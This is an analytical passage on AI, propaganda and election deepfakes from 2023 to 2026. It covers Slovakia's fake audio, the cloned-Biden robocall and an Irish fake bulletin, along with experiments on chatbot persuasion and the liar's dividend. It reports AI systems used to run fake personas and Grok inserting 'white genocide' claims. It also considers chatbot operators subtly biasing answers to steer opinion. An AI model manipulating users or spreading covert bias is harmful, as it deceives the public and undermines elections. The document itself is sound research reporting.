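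Covert political operations have also used AI to try to influence people online. In April 2025 Anthropic described a business that used Claude to run more than a hundred fake personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a real person's post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. That June, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to covert operations from China, Russia, Iran and the Philippines, and its investigators said using AI had not generally brought the operations more engagement.

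In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, about a system for monitoring public opinion and producing tailored propaganda. The documents suggested that GoLaxy had collected data on members of the US Congress. The company denied running bot networks. The documents show that someone has tried to combine surveillance with manipulation, but they are poor evidence that the system works because they are the company's own account of its product.

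By 2026, political campaigns and covert operations were both reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with the public, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Their sources include a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. These conversations matter more than additional AI-written posts would, because conversation is the format that persuades people best in experiments.

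The publicly known operations have mostly reached few people, but they are the ones that somebody caught. AI companies can see only how people use their own models, so they have no record of an operator who runs an open model on a private computer. The companies also have a commercial reason to report that misuse of their products achieves little.

### Attention and trust

The media researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. In their view, a shortage of messages has never limited propaganda. The internet already contains far more falsehood than anyone could read, and most people see very little of it because they get their news from outlets they know. The small minority who consume a lot of misinformation usually go looking for it and already have plenty. Making propaganda cheaper to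 produce therefore adds to material that most people ignore.

Chen and colleagues' advertisement supports this argument, since more than 99% of the people who saw it never had a real conversation with the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of the argument. They point out that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Reaching more people therefore usually has a larger effect than improving the message. They also note that a 14-minute exchange, the median length in their attitude experiments, is hard to reproduce when nobody is paying the participants.

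The evidence suggests that people don't discount an argument because they know a machine is making it. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that claimed to be human and one that admitted to being an AI were equally persuasive. In Lin and colleagues' study, according to Nature Asia (2025), the AI persuaded people even though they knew it would try to. Suspicion of political bias does seem to make a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less successful with those who had been led to see it as politically biased. A chatbot that people regard as neutral would therefore be a better tool for propaganda than one that openly supports a party.

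The main reply to Simon, Altay and Mercier is that chatbots now have the audience that propagandists lack. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues put weekly users in the hundreds of millions. People use them by choice, often for advice, and some ask about politics. In Chen and colleagues' calculation, if 10% of the 130 million adults held the conversation instead of 1%, the number of votes would rise from 57,000 to 650,000.

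This reply implies that the manipulator would be the company that runs a chatbot rather than an outside propagandist. The company can decide which positions its chatbot will argue for, while a propagandist can't easily make ChatGPT argue for his cause. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such companies could gain power even if everyone had equal access to their models. In that case, manipulation would be a form of power concentration.

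A crude attempt to manipulate people through a chatbot would probably fail. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A slight bias in which facts a chatbot mentions first would be much harder to spot, and over millions of conversations it might matter more. But the large experiments measured models that were openly trying to persuade, usually once, so how far a slight, lasting bias would change people's views remains unknown.

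### How much of the manipulation chain holds

Even someone with a small open model can now easily produce persuasive messages in great numbers, although tailoring them to each reader makes them little more persuasive. Several large experiments in different countries provide strong evidence that these messages change people's views, but the changes are mostly shifts of a few points on a scale, and they fade over months.

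An outsider's plan is most likely to fail at getting the messages to people. A company with a popular chatbot already has a way to reach them, and so does a government that can give such a company orders.

No experiment has come close to showing that whoever sends the messages can steer the public. Participants heard only one side in each conversation, but in a free election a rival can buy the same AI. In every country Lin and colleagues studied, their chatbots were persuasive for both candidates, so two equally well-equipped campaigns might largely cancel each other out. A government that controlled the chatbots and blocked the alternatives would remove that protection, but it would then owe much of its hold on opinion to censorship.

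## Election deepfakes from 2023 to 2026

Before most large elections since 2023, people have warned that deepfakes might decide the result. Fakes did spread in several of those elections, which is the first step of information collapse. In New Hampshire and Ireland, the vote counts alone rule out the possibility that the fake changed the winner. In Slovakia, the most cited case, the fake probably didn't change the winner either, but the evidence is weaker.

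### The fear

Americans were already worried about election fakes before any of these cases. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2023 survey in which a research firm asked 1,000 US adults how concerned they were that AI "could be used to spread misinformation" in the 2024 presidential election. It found that 44.6% were very concerned and 38.8% somewhat concerned, which add up to the "four in five" that people quote. As in YouGov's survey on technology, the "somewhat" answers include mild misgivings, and the question was about whether AI could be used this way, not whether it would change the result.

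People who had used tools such as ChatGPT were about as worried as people who hadn't. People who watched television news about AI were more likely to be worried, with an odds ratio of 1.47. If 80% of people who didn't watch it were worried, for example, that ratio would mean about 85% of those who did were worried. The link was strongest among people over 65. It doesn't show that television caused the worry, because worried people may watch more news, and the researchers didn't examine the programmes' content.

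Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 to rate their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI, from 1 to 7. Respondents were most concerned about realistic photos and audio clips circulating "to try to influence an election with false information". Almost 40% were extremely concerned, and another 18% very concerned. This outcome ranked above phone scams and losing one's job to AI, which is often the most common fear in other polls. Most of the other items were about robots, such as robots teaching small children to read, or the police, and none concerned propaganda in general.

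In this survey, people who had used an AI tool were about a quarter of a point less worried across all eight concerns combined. They may have been less worried about robot doctors and carers but as worried as everyone else about elections, which could explain why the two surveys seem to disagree.

### Slovakia, September 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, a video began to circulate in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. The video was only a still image with AI-made voices, and the sound was so poor that whoever made it had added subtitles. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, pieced together how it spread on 28 September:

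- Shortly after 10 a.m., someone created the file, according to its metadata.
- At 12:05 p.m., Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court, forwarded it on the messaging app Telegram from a private account called "Gabika Ha".
- Around 3 p.m., the former MP Peter Marček posted it on two Facebook accounts.
- About an hour later, the police warned the public about fake recordings.
- Shortly before 10 p.m., fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published an article explaining that the conversation was not authentic.

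The fact-checkers had started work at 3:45 p.m. They had no reliable software for detecting AI-made audio, so they asked specialists and pointed out passages where the intonation was unnatural. Facebook labelled the video as false the same day, but Marček left it up. Slovakia bans media discussion of the election in the last two days of a campaign, which made it harder for journalists to respond, though the police and AFP still did.

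The fake had more than 100,000 views on Facebook, about half of them through Marček's posts, another 30,000 from one Instagram post, and 13,000 from Harabin's post on Telegram. It also spread by email and WhatsApp, where nobody counted how many people received it. Tomáš Kriššák, a Slovak specialist in online disinformation, told The Times that hundreds of thousands had heard it (*Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?*, 2023).

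Exit polls put Progressive Slovakia several points ahead, but it lost to Robert Fico's pro-Russian Smer party, with 18% of the vote to Smer's 23%. This reversal is the main reason people think the fake worked. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) offers the simpler explanation that many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and wouldn't talk to them. It also points to years of pro-Russian disinformation, old cultural ties with Russia and a government that only 18% of Slovaks trusted. Even Tomáš Valášek, the vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, told The Times that his party had done better than its rival among people who made up their minds in the last days.

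About 3 million people voted, so a five-point lead is about 150,000 votes. Each voter who switches between the two parties changes the gap by two votes, so the fake would have had to make roughly 75,000 people switch to produce the whole lead. That is more than half of the 130,000 views on Facebook and Instagram, even if every view was a different voter. If 300,000 people heard the fake, a quarter of them would have had to switch. In the chatbot experiments, ten minutes of tailored argument usually moved opinions by only a few points, and many of the people who received this recording were in Telegram channels that already supported Fico.

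The fake could also have made Fico's supporters more likely to vote, without changing anyone's mind. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the Slovak fact-checking group Demagog thought this possible, and *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that it happened, though it calls its own analysis speculative. Each extra voter adds only one vote to the lead, so to account for the whole lead, the fake would have had to bring out 150,000 people who would otherwise have stayed at home. It may still have brought out some voters, but no one can say how many.

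The recording may have mattered more for trust in elections than for the result. CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, a report by a Central European network of fact-checkers and researchers, reports that 53% of Slovaks thought the elections could be manipulated, and that Smer and the far-right party Republika had been promoting that idea since early 2023. The fake fitted this existing suspicion. All the relevant parties still accepted the result, including Republika, which narrowly missed entering parliament. A fake that accused the eventual winner of fraud would have been more dangerous, because the losers would have had a reason to keep using it.

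No one has identified who made the recording. On the day it appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to rig the election for Progressive Slovakia, but a Slovak interior ministry official said he couldn't prove a connection. The police first decided the recording was too unconvincing to justify a criminal investigation. A prosecutor made them investigate, but they stopped in October 2024 because they couldn't trace the person who made it. The prosecutor then ordered them to reopen the case.

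### New Hampshire, January 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democratic voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November.

The political consultant Steve Kramer had commissioned the recording. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a ruling by the US communications regulator, describes how little work it took. Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 on Saturday morning. By 10:13 he had two versions, made with software from the company ElevenLabs, for $150. The number he chose to display on recipients' phones belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was running a write-in campaign for Biden, whose name was not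 on the ballot. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, a calling company had placed 9,581 calls.

The false number exposed the calls almost immediately. The first confused recipient rang it at about 6:17 p.m., while the calls were still going out, and ten more people had tried it by around eight. The number belonged to a Democrat, who left dinner to start correcting the story and reported the calls to the state on Monday morning. That day the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office announced in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) that the voice appeared to be artificial, so voters had a public warning before polling day. It took another month to find out who was behind the calls, and then only because the magician went public.

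Biden won with about 79,000 write-in votes, roughly 55,000 more than his nearest rival, Dean Phillips. He would still have won easily even if each of the 9,581 calls had kept a different supporter at home, though this doesn't show how many people did stay at home. Three voters who had received the call and the League of Women Voters sued Kramer. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), all three voters had realised that the voice wasn't Biden's, and all three voted. But people who sue over a fake phone call probably follow politics more closely than most, so they can't represent all the recipients.

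Kramer had worked for Phillips, whose campaign denied any involvement. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. A jury acquitted him in June 2025 of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He argued in his defence that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had refused to recognise its date. He never appeared in the civil case, and the judge ordered him to pay each of the three voters $7,500. He told reporters he wouldn't pay, and he has also refused to pay a $6 million FCC fine, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The company that transmitted the calls agreed to pay $1 million.

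The FCC set the fine by checking 3,000 of the calls, charging $1,000 for each and doubling the total because the conduct was so serious. Neither the fine nor the damages depended on proof that anyone had been fooled, so there is no official estimate of how many voters believed the message.

### Ireland, October 2025

Three days before Ireland's presidential election on 24 October 2025, a Facebook account calling itself "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake news bulletin imitating RTÉ, the public broadcaster. AI versions of RTÉ journalists reported that the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and an AI version of Connolly confirmed it. The bulletin claimed that the vote would not go ahead because her rival, Heather Humphreys, had won automatically. Irish newspapers reported nearly 30,000 views in about six hours before Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the account. Connolly condemned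 the video and complained to the Electoral Commission.

Connolly won 63% of the vote and led by almost 490,000 votes. Even if every view of the deepfake had come from a different one of her supporters, who then stayed at home, she would still have won by about 460,000.

The video was much more sophisticated than the Slovak deepfake, with moving faces and a realistic studio, but its claim was much easier to check. Anyone could turn on RTÉ, whereas no one could quickly prove that Šimečka's alleged private conversation had never happened. A false claim about whether an election is taking place is most dangerous when voters have no time to check it. The account stayed up for six hours, which on polling day would have covered a large part of the voting.

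### The American midterms, November 2026

In October 2025, during a federal government shutdown in the run-up to the midterms, the campaign committee for Senate Republicans published a deepfake under its own name that became well known. The video showed Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, saying "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a news outlet about the politics of the shutdown, but not on camera. The committee used AI to create the footage and disclosed this in a small label.

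Fact-checkers could show that Schumer had never made that speech, but they had little else to expose, because the quotation was real and the dispute was about the context the video left out. A label tells viewers that the pictures are artificial, but they still see him gloating. This deception is milder than that of the Slovak recording, but it may be more useful to a campaign because the party can defend the video and keep it online.

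A party also starts with an audience, while an anonymous faker has to find one. In Slovakia, the recording reached most of its viewers only after politicians shared it, and De Nadal and Jančárik argue that research on misinformation should pay more attention to politicians who spread it. They point out that a politician who shares a deepfake can claim to have believed it was real.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but this is almost no evidence of the video's effect. The election came thirteen months after the video, Schumer's seat was not up, and voters had seen many other messages by then. The result is consistent with the video having no effect, losing the Democrats a few votes, or annoying people enough to win them some.

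### Counting the fakes

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in 2024 elections, from a list compiled by the magazine *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. For the deceptive half, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost little. They concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than supply.

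The New Hampshire calls partly support this argument. Kramer could have hired an impressionist, perhaps for a few hundred dollars, and the calls would probably have worked about as well. But an impressionist might have refused or taken longer, while the software produced two versions in just over an hour. A cost comparison for a single fake is also a poor guide for someone who wants thousands of different ones.

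The News Literacy Project, an American charity, catalogued about 1,000 pieces of misinformation about the 2024 US election and found AI-made content in about 6% of them. Ordinary tricks, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph, were far more common. The collection isn't a random sample, but it seems unlikely to have missed most of the AI fakes, because journalists were looking for them.

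The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, published a series of studies in 2024. In the first, its researchers looked at 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, and found signs of AI interference in 19. They saw no clear sign that results had differed from what polls had predicted. This is a crude test, because polls can miss by several points without any deepfakes, as the Slovak exit polls seem to have done. Later that year the researchers identified 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. The fakes mostly reached people who already agreed with them. After the US presidential election, the researchers reported no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result, but cautioned that the data were insufficient to be sure.

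Counts of AI use give a very different impression. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of scientists, reported in 2025 that AI had played some part in about 80% of the competitive elections it examined from 2024, and it recorded 215 incidents. This is consistent with the Turing Institute's findings, because a fake can appear in an election without many people seeing it or changing their votes.

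These counts all cover elections up to the end of 2024. In 2025, Google and OpenAI released video generators that also produce speech, and anyone could then make a convincing fake news bulletin in minutes. The counts are therefore good evidence about the first wave of election deepfakes but weak evidence about 2026.

### Why nobody can measure the effect

Votes are secret, so researchers can't compare what someone saw with how they voted. They can ask voters, but people forget what they have seen, and some won't admit they believed a fake.

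If the Slovak recording lowered Progressive Slovakia's support from 18% to 17% among the people who heard it, a pollster would need to interview about 23,000 people who had heard it and 23,000 who hadn't to detect the change reliably. This assumes the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. The 130,000 recorded views are equivalent to about 3% of Slovakia's 4.4 million registered voters, so finding enough listeners would take more than 750,000 interviews. Even then, the listeners would have differed from everyone else before hearing the recording, since many followed pro-Fico channels.

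An effect that small would have cost the party about 1,300 votes, far too few to change the result in Slovakia. The same loss could decide a very close election, and pollsters would be just as unable to detect it. The failure to find an effect is therefore good evidence against one deepfake swinging a national election by several points, but not against small effects in close races.

Lists of deepfakes, like those of propaganda operations, include only what somebody noticed, and even the number of people who saw a known fake is often a guess. Kőváry Sólymos searched for the Slovak recording with CrowdTangle, a tool that Meta then provided for tracking public posts. She found 47 posts matching her keywords in the last week of September, and only 20 of them were about the fake. AFP's fact-checker counted more than 100,000 views. The video had spread mainly through personal accounts, which CrowdTangle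 didn't cover. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, before the Irish election and the midterms.

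## Experiments on fakes, doubt and trust in real evidence

An election deepfake does damage when people believe it, but information collapse also requires people to stop believing genuine recordings. Experiments have found that fakes, and warnings about them, make people less sure of what they see. However, the measured losses of trust are small, and in the largest field experiment readers responded by making more visits to a newspaper they trusted.

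### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019) for the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing a real recording as fake. He could instead forge a recording that seems to clear him, but that takes technology and someone might expose the forgery. Calling the real recording fake becomes more believable as people learn how good deepfakes are, so the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes".

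Chesney and Citron expected authoritarian leaders to gain most, because when people can't settle what happened, power goes to whoever has the most prominent opinion. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt had said something similar in an early 1970s interview with the French writer Roger Errera. She said that if everybody always lies to you, you end up believing nothing, rather than believing the lies, and "a people that no longer can believe anything cannot make up its mind". Anyone, she said, can then do as they please with such a people.

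Arendt was describing a government that has abolished the free press and has to keep changing its lies to suit the politics of the day. Deepfakes come from many people with different aims, and in a country with a free press the public can still check them. Her remark explains why a ruler might welcome general disbelief, but it doesn't show that fakes alone would produce it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quantifies the dividend as one minus the probability that an audience assigns to a genuine recording being genuine. Suppose people believe that 5% of damaging recordings are fake and have no other information. A politician caught on tape then has a dividend of 5%. If news reports convince them that the figure is 30%, his dividend rises to 30%, although the tape is the same. In practice people do have other information, such as who published the recording and whether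 anyone else was in the room.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about the International Criminal Court, argues that a claim that evidence is fake "need not ultimately persuade" the judges to be useful in the proceedings. It gives the example of a commander who says that someone cloned his voice on a video of an unlawful order. Presumably the prosecution would have to spend time and money proving the video authentic.

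### How well people spot fakes

People usually can't easily tell which recordings are fake, which makes it more reasonable to doubt them. Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled the results of 56 papers in 2024 and put people's overall accuracy at about 55%, which they couldn't distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. In an online quiz that Microsoft researchers reported on in 2025, some 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements of images and were right 62% of the time. The same year, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that people recognised a cloned voice as AI-made only about 60% of the time. When people heard a clone next to the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time.

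Participants in these experiments are usually alert to the possibility of fakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), for example, 136 adults judged 20 photographs of the kind that might be used as court evidence. The researchers told them beforehand that some might be AI-made, and half were. People scrolling on their phones get no such warning and see a much lower proportion of fakes.

At that lower proportion, most of the videos a viewer rejects as fake can be genuine, just as most of the people flagged by a surveillance test can be innocent when real targets are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 videos are fake and a viewer judges both fake and genuine ones correctly 62% of the time. The viewer catches about 6 of the fakes but also rejects about 376 of the 990 genuine videos, so 98% of the videos they reject are genuine. In ordinary life people avoid this by believing most of what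 they see. A campaign that taught them to examine everything, without making them better at spotting fakes, would mostly lead them to reject more genuine videos.

In two American survey experiments published in 2022, general warnings about deepfakes didn't help people spot manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to call real ones fake. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even if the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines false.

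Spotting a fake doesn't always undo the harm either. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which deepfakes made people think worse of politicians even when viewers realised the videos were fake. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the footage but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the bad feeling faded within a week.

### Deceived or unsure

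The best-known test of whether deepfakes cause doubt used a video that BuzzFeed made in 2018 as a public warning. In it, Barack Obama seems to crudely insult Donald Trump, until a split screen reveals the comedian Jordan Peele doing the voice. *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* summarises an experiment in which Vaccari and Chadwick showed versions of this video to 2,005 British adults. Some saw a 4- or 26-second cut that ended with the insult, and others saw the whole video with its explanation. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

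| Version | Said yes | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, no explanation | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds, no explanation | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Whole video | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The shortened videos fooled no more people than the complete one, but people who saw a shortened version were 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure. This result is often quoted as proof that deepfakes destroy trust. The experiment did measure trust in news on social media, and unsure people scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale.

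0.085 × 0.175 ≈ 0.015 points

That is half of one per cent of the scale's range. The link between doubt and distrust is also less certain than the link between the video and doubt, because the researchers could randomly assign which video people saw but not whether they became unsure. They did control for how much people had trusted such news beforehand.

Everyone in the experiment saw some version of the deepfake, so we can't tell whether the shortened videos lowered trust or the explanation raised it. The question's wording may also have inflated the number of people who were unsure, since nobody can know everything Obama has said in private.

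The headline of Vaccari and Chadwick's summary goes well beyond this, because they asked only about social media, not "all news media". Chadwick (2020), in *New article*, complained that the *Washington Post*, which first published the summary, had changed the headline without asking and had somewhat misrepresented the findings. The two researchers do think there is a longer-term danger of a spiral in which fakes create uncertainty, uncertainty leads to distrust, and distrust makes people careless about what they share. Their experiment tested one viewing of one video, so it can't show whether the spiral happens.

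### Politicians who call a scandal fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely claiming that real scandals are fake. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, 15,287 Americans learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive. Some read a transcript, and others saw the video. Participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false denial, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. At the end, the researchers told participants that they had written the denials.

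One kind of denial suggested that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally round. Both worked against a written report, raising support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers in this field consider a medium-sized effect. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed a politician who had stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who had called the report fake.

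When the evidence was a video, three of the four tests found no gain in support. The exception was the appeal to supporters in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in February 2021. Growing awareness could explain the change, as Chesney and Citron would predict. But the later experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different survey panel.

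The liar's dividend was therefore smallest for video, the kind of evidence that gave rise to the idea. Comparisons with other responses to a scandal are also evidence against a large role for deepfakes. Claiming that a written report was misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologising did, but by only 0.06 more than a plain denial, and the latter difference could be due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before anyone could fake a video, and the experiments don't show that mentioning fakes makes a denial much more effective.

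The false claims didn't reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing. Only 23% to 33% of participants trusted the media to begin with, so trust had little room to fall. Trust was lower after a false claim than after an apology, probably because a politician who apologises confirms that the journalists were right. The effect on belief was less clear. In the last experiment, the researchers asked whether the politician had "really said" the words. When the politician didn't reply, 44% thought so, but only 35% or 36% did after a false claim. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions had found no reliable change.

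In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain. That is encouraging, as long as the fact-check reaches the people who heard the denial and they trust whoever wrote it.

All of these experiments took place before the public could make convincing video from a short written instruction. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, a Brookings article for a general audience, the team said that false claims about video might work better as people became more aware of deepfakes. A newer experiment suggests that this concern was justified. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, concluded that calling genuine audiovisual evidence fake "may indeed be a successful strategy" for politicians. This one experiment doesn't outweigh three null results, but it is more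 relevant to current technology.

### Genuine footage that people called AI

In September 2025, reporters asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag from an upper window of the White House. His staff had already told journalists that it showed a contractor doing maintenance, but Trump said it was probably AI. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI. He had little to gain from denying such a trivial video, but he accurately described the liar's dividend, the advantage people get from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake.

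That same day Trump announced that American forces had struck a boat from Venezuela, and published footage. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said the video appeared to be AI-made, citing an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini. Reuters ran initial checks and found no sign of manipulation. Within about ten days, Venezuela's interior minister was accusing the United States of murdering the people on board, which makes sense only if the strike was real. The government could easily make the claim of fakery and drop it once it was no longer useful.

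In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, released a video to show that he was alive, and some viewers took it for AI. The doubts came from the audience rather than from someone trying to escape blame. The Wikipedia article *Liar's dividend* cites a *New York Times* report that connected the episode with the AI-made war footage then in circulation. According to a blog post, *Liar's Dividend*, Netanyahu appeared in another video from a café two days later and held up his hands to show that he had five fingers on each, since AI images used to get fingers wrong. Despite his access to publicity, he had trouble proving he was alive to people who had been seeing fakes for days.

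Sudan is the only one of these cases with figures for how many people doubted real evidence. Its army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by a general known as Hmedti, since 2023. Early in the war, army supporters claimed that he was dead and that all footage of him was fake. Some versions of the story involved a twin or a humanoid robot. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that detection tools contradicted the claim that the footage was AI-made, but that well-known politicians had said he was dead. In a survey published in 2025 by the Sudanese outlet Beam Reports, 378 people had seen a video of Hmedti after hearing that he was dead. Of these, 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest distrusted it or weren't sure.

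Nearly half is far more than one would expect from any of the experiments. The survey combines outright disbelief with doubt, and some doubters may have suspected a lookalike rather than AI. Still, the case shows what can happen when people strongly want to disbelieve (a third of those surveyed said they had been happy to hear of his death), politicians they follow tell them to, and the rumour lasts for years. The experiments included none of these conditions.

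### A newspaper's quiz

If people can't tell real pictures from fake ones, they might trust everything less, or might value a newspaper that checks its pictures. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German daily. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two quizzes about three pairs of pictures. One group had to identify the AI-generated picture in each pair. The control group saw only real photographs and had to name the countries where they were taken.

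Readers in the AI group answered only 28% of the questions correctly, and only about 2% got all three right. Each question had four possible answers (left, right, both or neither), so guessing would have produced about 25%. Readers who realised that each pair contained exactly one fake could have got about half right by guessing between the two pictures. The newspaper wanted to show how hard the task is and presumably chose difficult pictures, so the score doesn't measure how well Germans spot fakes in general.

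Readers who had taken the AI quiz were more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. They also trusted every news source slightly less.

| Source | Trust in the control group (0 to 3) | Change after the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| Public television (ARD and ZDF) | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| *Bild*, a tabloid | 0.82 | −0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
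| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

These changes are statistically reliable because the sample was large, but they are tiny. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by less than 1% of its starting value, compared with about 12% for X, although X's starting score was near zero, which makes a small change look large in percentage terms. The average fall across all sources was about 0.05 standard deviations, half the figure in the abstract of Campante and colleagues' 2025 working paper.

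The readers' behaviour changed in the opposite direction. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5% more often than the control group, but that effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant after the first week. After five months, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions than in the control group. Few readers cancel within five months, so the difference was only 1.2 percentage points, or roughly 37 people in a group of about 3,000.

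The economists explain this with a simple model in which readers want accurate information and prefer the source with the smallest errors. Suppose a good newspaper's errors have size 1 and social media's have size 2. Fakes add 4 to social media's errors but only 1 to the newspaper's, because the newspaper has staff who check. The newspaper's errors have doubled to 2, so readers are right to trust it less. But social media's errors are now 6, which is three times the newspaper's instead of twice, so readers have more reason to choose the newspaper. The argument fails for an outlet that can't keep fakes out much better than its rivals.

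The newspaper also benefits from the result, and its data scientist Felix Hagemeister is one of the four researchers. They estimate the extra subscription income at €456,000 a year. But the team registered the experiment's main comparisons in advance and measured what readers did as well as what they said. In February 2026 the team surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no lasting change in concern or trust. A larger trial, with about 100,000 of the newspaper's subscribers, ended in October 2025, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025).

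### General distrust or a retreat to trusted sources

One short quiz lowered trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* along with trust in everything else, so people who expect information collapse can argue that years of fakes might wear down trust in every source. Nobody has run an experiment long enough to rule this out. But the effects would have to add up, and the evidence so far suggests that they fade. Readers also kept reading, though one would expect them to stop if they had decided that no source could be believed.

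The German experiment is weak evidence about other people, because its participants were readers who already rated their trust in the newspaper near the top of the scale. The extra visits came from the heaviest readers, who normally visited the site more than eleven times a day, while those who rarely visited came no more often after the quiz. The quiz therefore seems to have strengthened an existing habit. Many of the Americans in Schiff and colleagues' experiments trust no newspaper, so they have no such habit to return to.

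People who turn to sources they trust may turn to different ones. beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* describes the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* as centre-left. A conservative who took the same quiz might have gone to a conservative paper, and a conspiracy theorist to a favourite channel on Telegram. Some evidence suggests that people judge fakes by party. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that in experiments with 5,724 Americans in 2020, people were more likely to doubt a scandal that reflected badly on their own side, whatever the evidence for it. The rumour about Hmedti also came from his enemies.

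But the division isn't complete. Schiff and colleagues found that when a politician blamed his opponents, his support rose by 0.28 standard deviations among voters of his own party and by 0.17 among voters of the other party, though they had expected him to win over only his own side. People with different loyalties can also come to accept the same facts if the sources they trust check independently and agree, as the police and the fact-checkers did about the Slovak recording. Falling back on trusted sources does the most harm where one group's trusted source is lying, as seems to have happened in Sudan.

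One proposal would give everyone the same way to check a recording: cameras would attach a digital signature that any later change would break. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that this would eliminate the liar's dividend for signed recordings but increase it for unsigned ones. In the earlier example of 95 genuine recordings and 5 fakes, if 90 of the genuine ones were signed, the unsigned recordings would be 5 genuine and 5 fake, and the dividend on each of those genuine ones would rise from 5% to 50%. News agencies could afford the new cameras quickly, but a bystander who filmed a police beating on an old phone would be easier to call a liar than before.

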